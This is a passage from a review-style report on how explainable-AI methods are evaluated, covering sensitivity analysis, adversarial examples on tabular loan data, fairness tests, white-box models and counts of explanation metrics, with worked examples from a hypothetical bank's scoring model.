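The last two purposes account for 87 of the 124 methods. One objection is that most of these methods test or repair models and don't explain them. Linardatos and colleagues support this when they write that disparate impact testing, which compares a model's predictions and errors between groups, gives no insight into the causes of a bias, and that adversarial examples serve to mislead a model, not to explain it. Many of the fairness methods produce a new model. In one called massaging, a program finds the people in the training data who were most likely victims or beneficiaries of discrimination, changes some of their recorded outcomes, and trains a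 model on the result. The new model is fairer, but it doesn't explain why the old one refused an applicant.

In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods. These papers sort methods mainly by whether the explanation is built into the model, which models the method works on, whether it explains one prediction or all of them, how it works and what it returns. None of the main categories he found is for testing fairness or sensitivity.

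The 14 traditional sensitivity methods explain a model by giving each feature a number for its influence on the output, much as averaged SHAP values do. Adversarial examples and most of the fairness methods don't explain a model.

### Traditional sensitivity analysis

The best-known of these methods, named after Sobol, divides the variance of a model's output among its inputs. A feature's first-order index is the share of the variance that it accounts for alone:

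$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(X)\big)}$$

If applicants' income and repayment ratings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score from the bank's model $f=x_1x_2$ has a variance of 7/144. Given only an applicant's income rating, the expected score is $x_1/2$, which has a variance of 3/144. Income and repayment history therefore each have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. The remaining 1/7 of the variance comes from their joint effect. Adding this to a feature's own share gives its total-effect index, which is 4/7 for both features.

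The Morris method changes one feature at a time by a fixed step, from many starting points, and records how much the output changes per unit change in the feature. In the bank's model, the effect of income equals the applicant's repayment rating, so it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If income had the same effect everywhere, the standard deviation would be 0. A large standard deviation means that the effect is curved or depends on another feature, but the method can't distinguish between the two. Other methods compare the whole distribution of the output with and without a feature held fixed, because variance is sometimes a poor summary of that distribution.

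The 14 methods date from 1973 to 2013, and one software package, SALib, includes them all. The methods describe how a model behaves across all applicants, so they can't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that fool a model, exist for tables and text as well as images. The fast gradient sign method finds one in a single step:

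$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error when the true outcome is $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. Suppose an applicant who would default has ratings of (0.70, 0.70). She scores 0.49, so the bank, which approves scores of at least 0.5, rightly refuses her. Raising either rating increases the error, so the method adds $\varepsilon$ to both. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ she scores 0.504 and gets the loan.

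A counterfactual explanation could recommend that an applicant improve her ratings. If she improves them, she has followed advice, but if she only misreports them, she has attacked the model. A bank can defend itself by raising its cut-off, but honest applicants then have to meet the higher standard too. Linardatos and colleagues describe a proof by Milli and colleagues that when people can manipulate their features, more accurate decisions always place a greater burden on deserving applicants. The extra burden can fall most heavily on already disadvantaged groups. So a bank that makes its predictions less sensitive to manipulation should also check how this affects fairness.

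Linardatos and colleagues report that studies of sensitivity include "minimal work" on tabular data. Their tables show that this is true only of adversarial examples, since all 14 traditional methods they list are for tabular data. They also missed some early work on adversarial examples. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) lists two general attacks on tabular models from 2019 and several more from 2020.

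### Have adversarial tests reached tables since?

By early 2025, Dyrmishi and colleagues had found 53 studies with 61 different attacks on tabular models. The number of new studies peaked in 2021 and then levelled off. Only five studies focused on finance, compared with 19 on cybersecurity, although many of the general attacks also apply to loan data.

Attacks designed for images don't carry over directly to data such as loan applications. Changing every pixel slightly leaves a photograph looking the same, but a small change to an application can give it impossible values. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. Some features, such as date of birth, can't change. Others can take only certain values, such as whole numbers or a fixed list of job types. Some depend on each other, as when total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Of the 53 studies, 44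 considered at least one of these constraints, but only 13 considered all three.

A small, valid change can also alter what an application means. Switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature, but if the bank then refuses her, the model's output may be correct. Only six of the studies checked whether their changes preserved the meaning of the record.

The same problem affects tests of explanations. A researcher who measures the stability of a loan explanation by adding random noise to the data may create applicants whose debts don't add up. A change in the explanation for such an applicant is little evidence of how stable it is for real ones. Tests can avoid this by comparing real people with similar records, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did for categorical data.

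Researchers have since built standard tests. For *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on four types of model and eleven data sets. They measured how often each attack succeeded and how noticeable its changes were, such as how many features it altered and whether the result still fitted the distribution of the data. They still call attacks on tabular data relatively underexplored. *FraudBench* (2026) adapts such tests to financial risk, where a bank's software can often reject an impossible record before it reaches the model.

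Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked newer models that predict from a set of example records without further training. Attacks built with these models also fooled random forests. Replacing some of the example records with attacked ones made the newer models more robust. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that models made of decision trees, which are common in finance, are vulnerable too.

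So the gap that Linardatos and colleagues described has narrowed considerably. But these studies test attacks on predictions, and the bank also needs to know whether an applicant can change her explanation by making small, plausible edits to her form. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which tests four attacks on peer-to-peer lending data, leaves evaluating robustness and explainability together to future research. The study of age ranges by Hwang and colleagues addresses part of the problem, but in that study the developer, rather than the applicant, manipulates the explanation.

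### Fairness tests beyond tables

The one text method among the 28 fairness methods deals with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Its developers found a direction in these numbers that captured gender stereotypes, even in embeddings trained on news articles, and wrote a program to remove the bias. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks similarly removed the directions for race and gender from language models' activations during hiring decisions.

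Tests of language models on hiring, lending and hate speech detection have greatly improved the coverage of text. These tests have their own weaknesses, but a bank that uses a language model no longer has to invent a test.

Progress on images is harder to see. Popoola and Sheppard divide research on fair explanations into seven branches, including one for graphs but none for images. The main experiments on explanation disparity, from Dai and colleagues in 2022 to GESD and MESD in 2026, all used tabular data. One practical reason is that a table often has a column for sex or race, which an auditor can use to sort people into groups or to change one person's group. With photographs, somebody has to label the people first, and changing a person's apparent race alters many pixels.

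Linardatos and colleagues also complain that fairness methods concentrate on groups and often ignore individuals. In their table, 18 of the 28 methods are global, eight are local and two are both. These counts fit the complaint, though a local method doesn't necessarily test individual fairness. The method for word embeddings, for example, counts as local. More recent work gives individuals more attention. EDiff and $\text{GPF}_{\text{FAE}}$ both compare individuals, but they average or pool the results, so a model can pass even if it treats a few people very differently.

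### Are white-box models still neglected?

The five white-box methods date from 2015 to 2019. Linardatos and colleagues write that such models are losing ground because they handle only one task well and can't match neural networks on images and language. This doesn't explain why researchers would neglect them for loan applications. The most cited of the five, an additive model with pairwise terms, achieved state-of-the-art accuracy in two medical applications on tabular data.

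Dembinsky and colleagues, whose 2025 review is the largest on testing explanations, also exclude white-box models. But they pass on a recommendation to train one on the same data as the black box and compare how well the two perform. If they perform about equally well, the white-box model may be the better choice, especially when the stakes are high. This seems like good advice for a bank, which would then not have to check whether a separate explanation is faithful.

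A white-box model can still discriminate, and retraining it on slightly different records can change the reasons for its decisions. Speith points out that even a readable type of model is readable only when it is small. A decision tree with thousands of branches may be as hard to understand as a neural network, even if a loan officer could follow a single applicant's path through it. Researchers who call a model white-box should therefore report its size and, ideally, test whether people can use it.

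### How many tests exist for each kind of explanation?

Dembinsky and colleagues asked a narrower question than Linardatos and colleagues did. They looked only for numerical tests of explanations that need no human participants. After going through 1,459 papers, they kept the 362 that had introduced a test or a variant of one, and sorted the tests into 41 groups, which they call metrics. They then matched each metric to the properties it measures, out of seven that a good explanation should have:

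- Parsimony means that the explanation is short and simple.
- Plausibility means that it fits what people would expect.
- Coverage means that the method can explain every case.
- Fidelity is their word for faithfulness.
- Continuity is their word for stability.
- Consistency means that repeated runs give the same explanation.
- Efficiency means that the method is fast and works on many models.

Fidelity gets the most attention. Eighteen metrics measure it directly and three measure it in part, while only two measure consistency. Having more metrics isn't necessarily better, since metrics for the same property often rank methods differently. The most widely used metric, with 119 sources, compares explanations with known or human-annotated answers. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human annotations show what people would look at, so a faithful explanation of a bad model gets a low score.

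Some types of explanation have far more metrics than others. The last column includes metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues think researchers could adapt to each type, even though nobody has reported using them on it.

| Type of explanation | Metrics in reported use | Including adaptable metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| White-box models that imitate the black box | 11 | 21 |
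| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written explanations | 2 | 17 |

Of the six metrics for concepts, five measure fidelity, one measures parsimony and none measures continuity. A developer who uses TCAV therefore has no established metric for its stability.

The figure of 17 for written explanations may be too high, because many metrics need a distance between two explanations, which is hard to define for prose. The figure of two is out of date, because Dembinsky and colleagues last searched the databases in January 2025, before Matton and colleagues, Arcuschin and colleagues and others published their tests.

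### Why fairness is missing from the list

Dembinsky and colleagues leave fairness out of the seven properties because they consider it a property of the model, not of the explanation. This is true of equal approval rates, but explanation disparity can come from the explanation method.

Filling this gap wouldn't require many new metrics. An auditor could take almost any of the 41 existing metrics, calculate its average score for each group and compare the results, as GESD does for continuity.

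Popoola and Sheppard attribute the gap to a split between researchers in fairness and explainability, which they describe as "two largely independent research fields". Explainability researchers have commonly assumed that a method informs every group equally well, while fairness researchers have commonly assumed that bias lies in a model's outcomes and not in its reasoning. A 2020 review by Linardatos and colleagues covered both subjects, but in separate categories with separate methods. Popoola and Sheppard also find that no metric measures whether people in every group can understand and use the explanations they receive.

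The table below assesses what researchers have tested, drawing on the counts by Dembinsky and colleagues, the classification by Popoola and Sheppard, and individual experiments up to 2026. "Well" means that several independent studies have tested the property on the kinds of data the method is mainly used for. "Thinly" means that there are only a few tests, or that they leave out important kinds of data. Results can be discouraging even for a well-tested property, such as the stability of saliency maps.

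The boundaries between families are partly a matter of convention. Speith found that some authors classify LIME as a surrogate model and others as a measure of feature importance. In this report, LIME counts as an attribution method.

| Family | Faithfulness | Stability | Equal quality for each group | Same reasons or equal costs for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Well | Well | Thinly, on tables only | Thinly, on tables only |
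| Counterfactual explanations | Well | Well | Thinly | Well |
| Imitation models and rules | Well | Thinly | Thinly | Thinly |
| Concepts and internal features | Thinly | Thinly | Not covered | Thinly |
| Written explanations | Well | Thinly | Not covered | Thinly |
| White-box models | Not needed, since the model is the explanation | Thinly | Not needed, for the same reason | Thinly |
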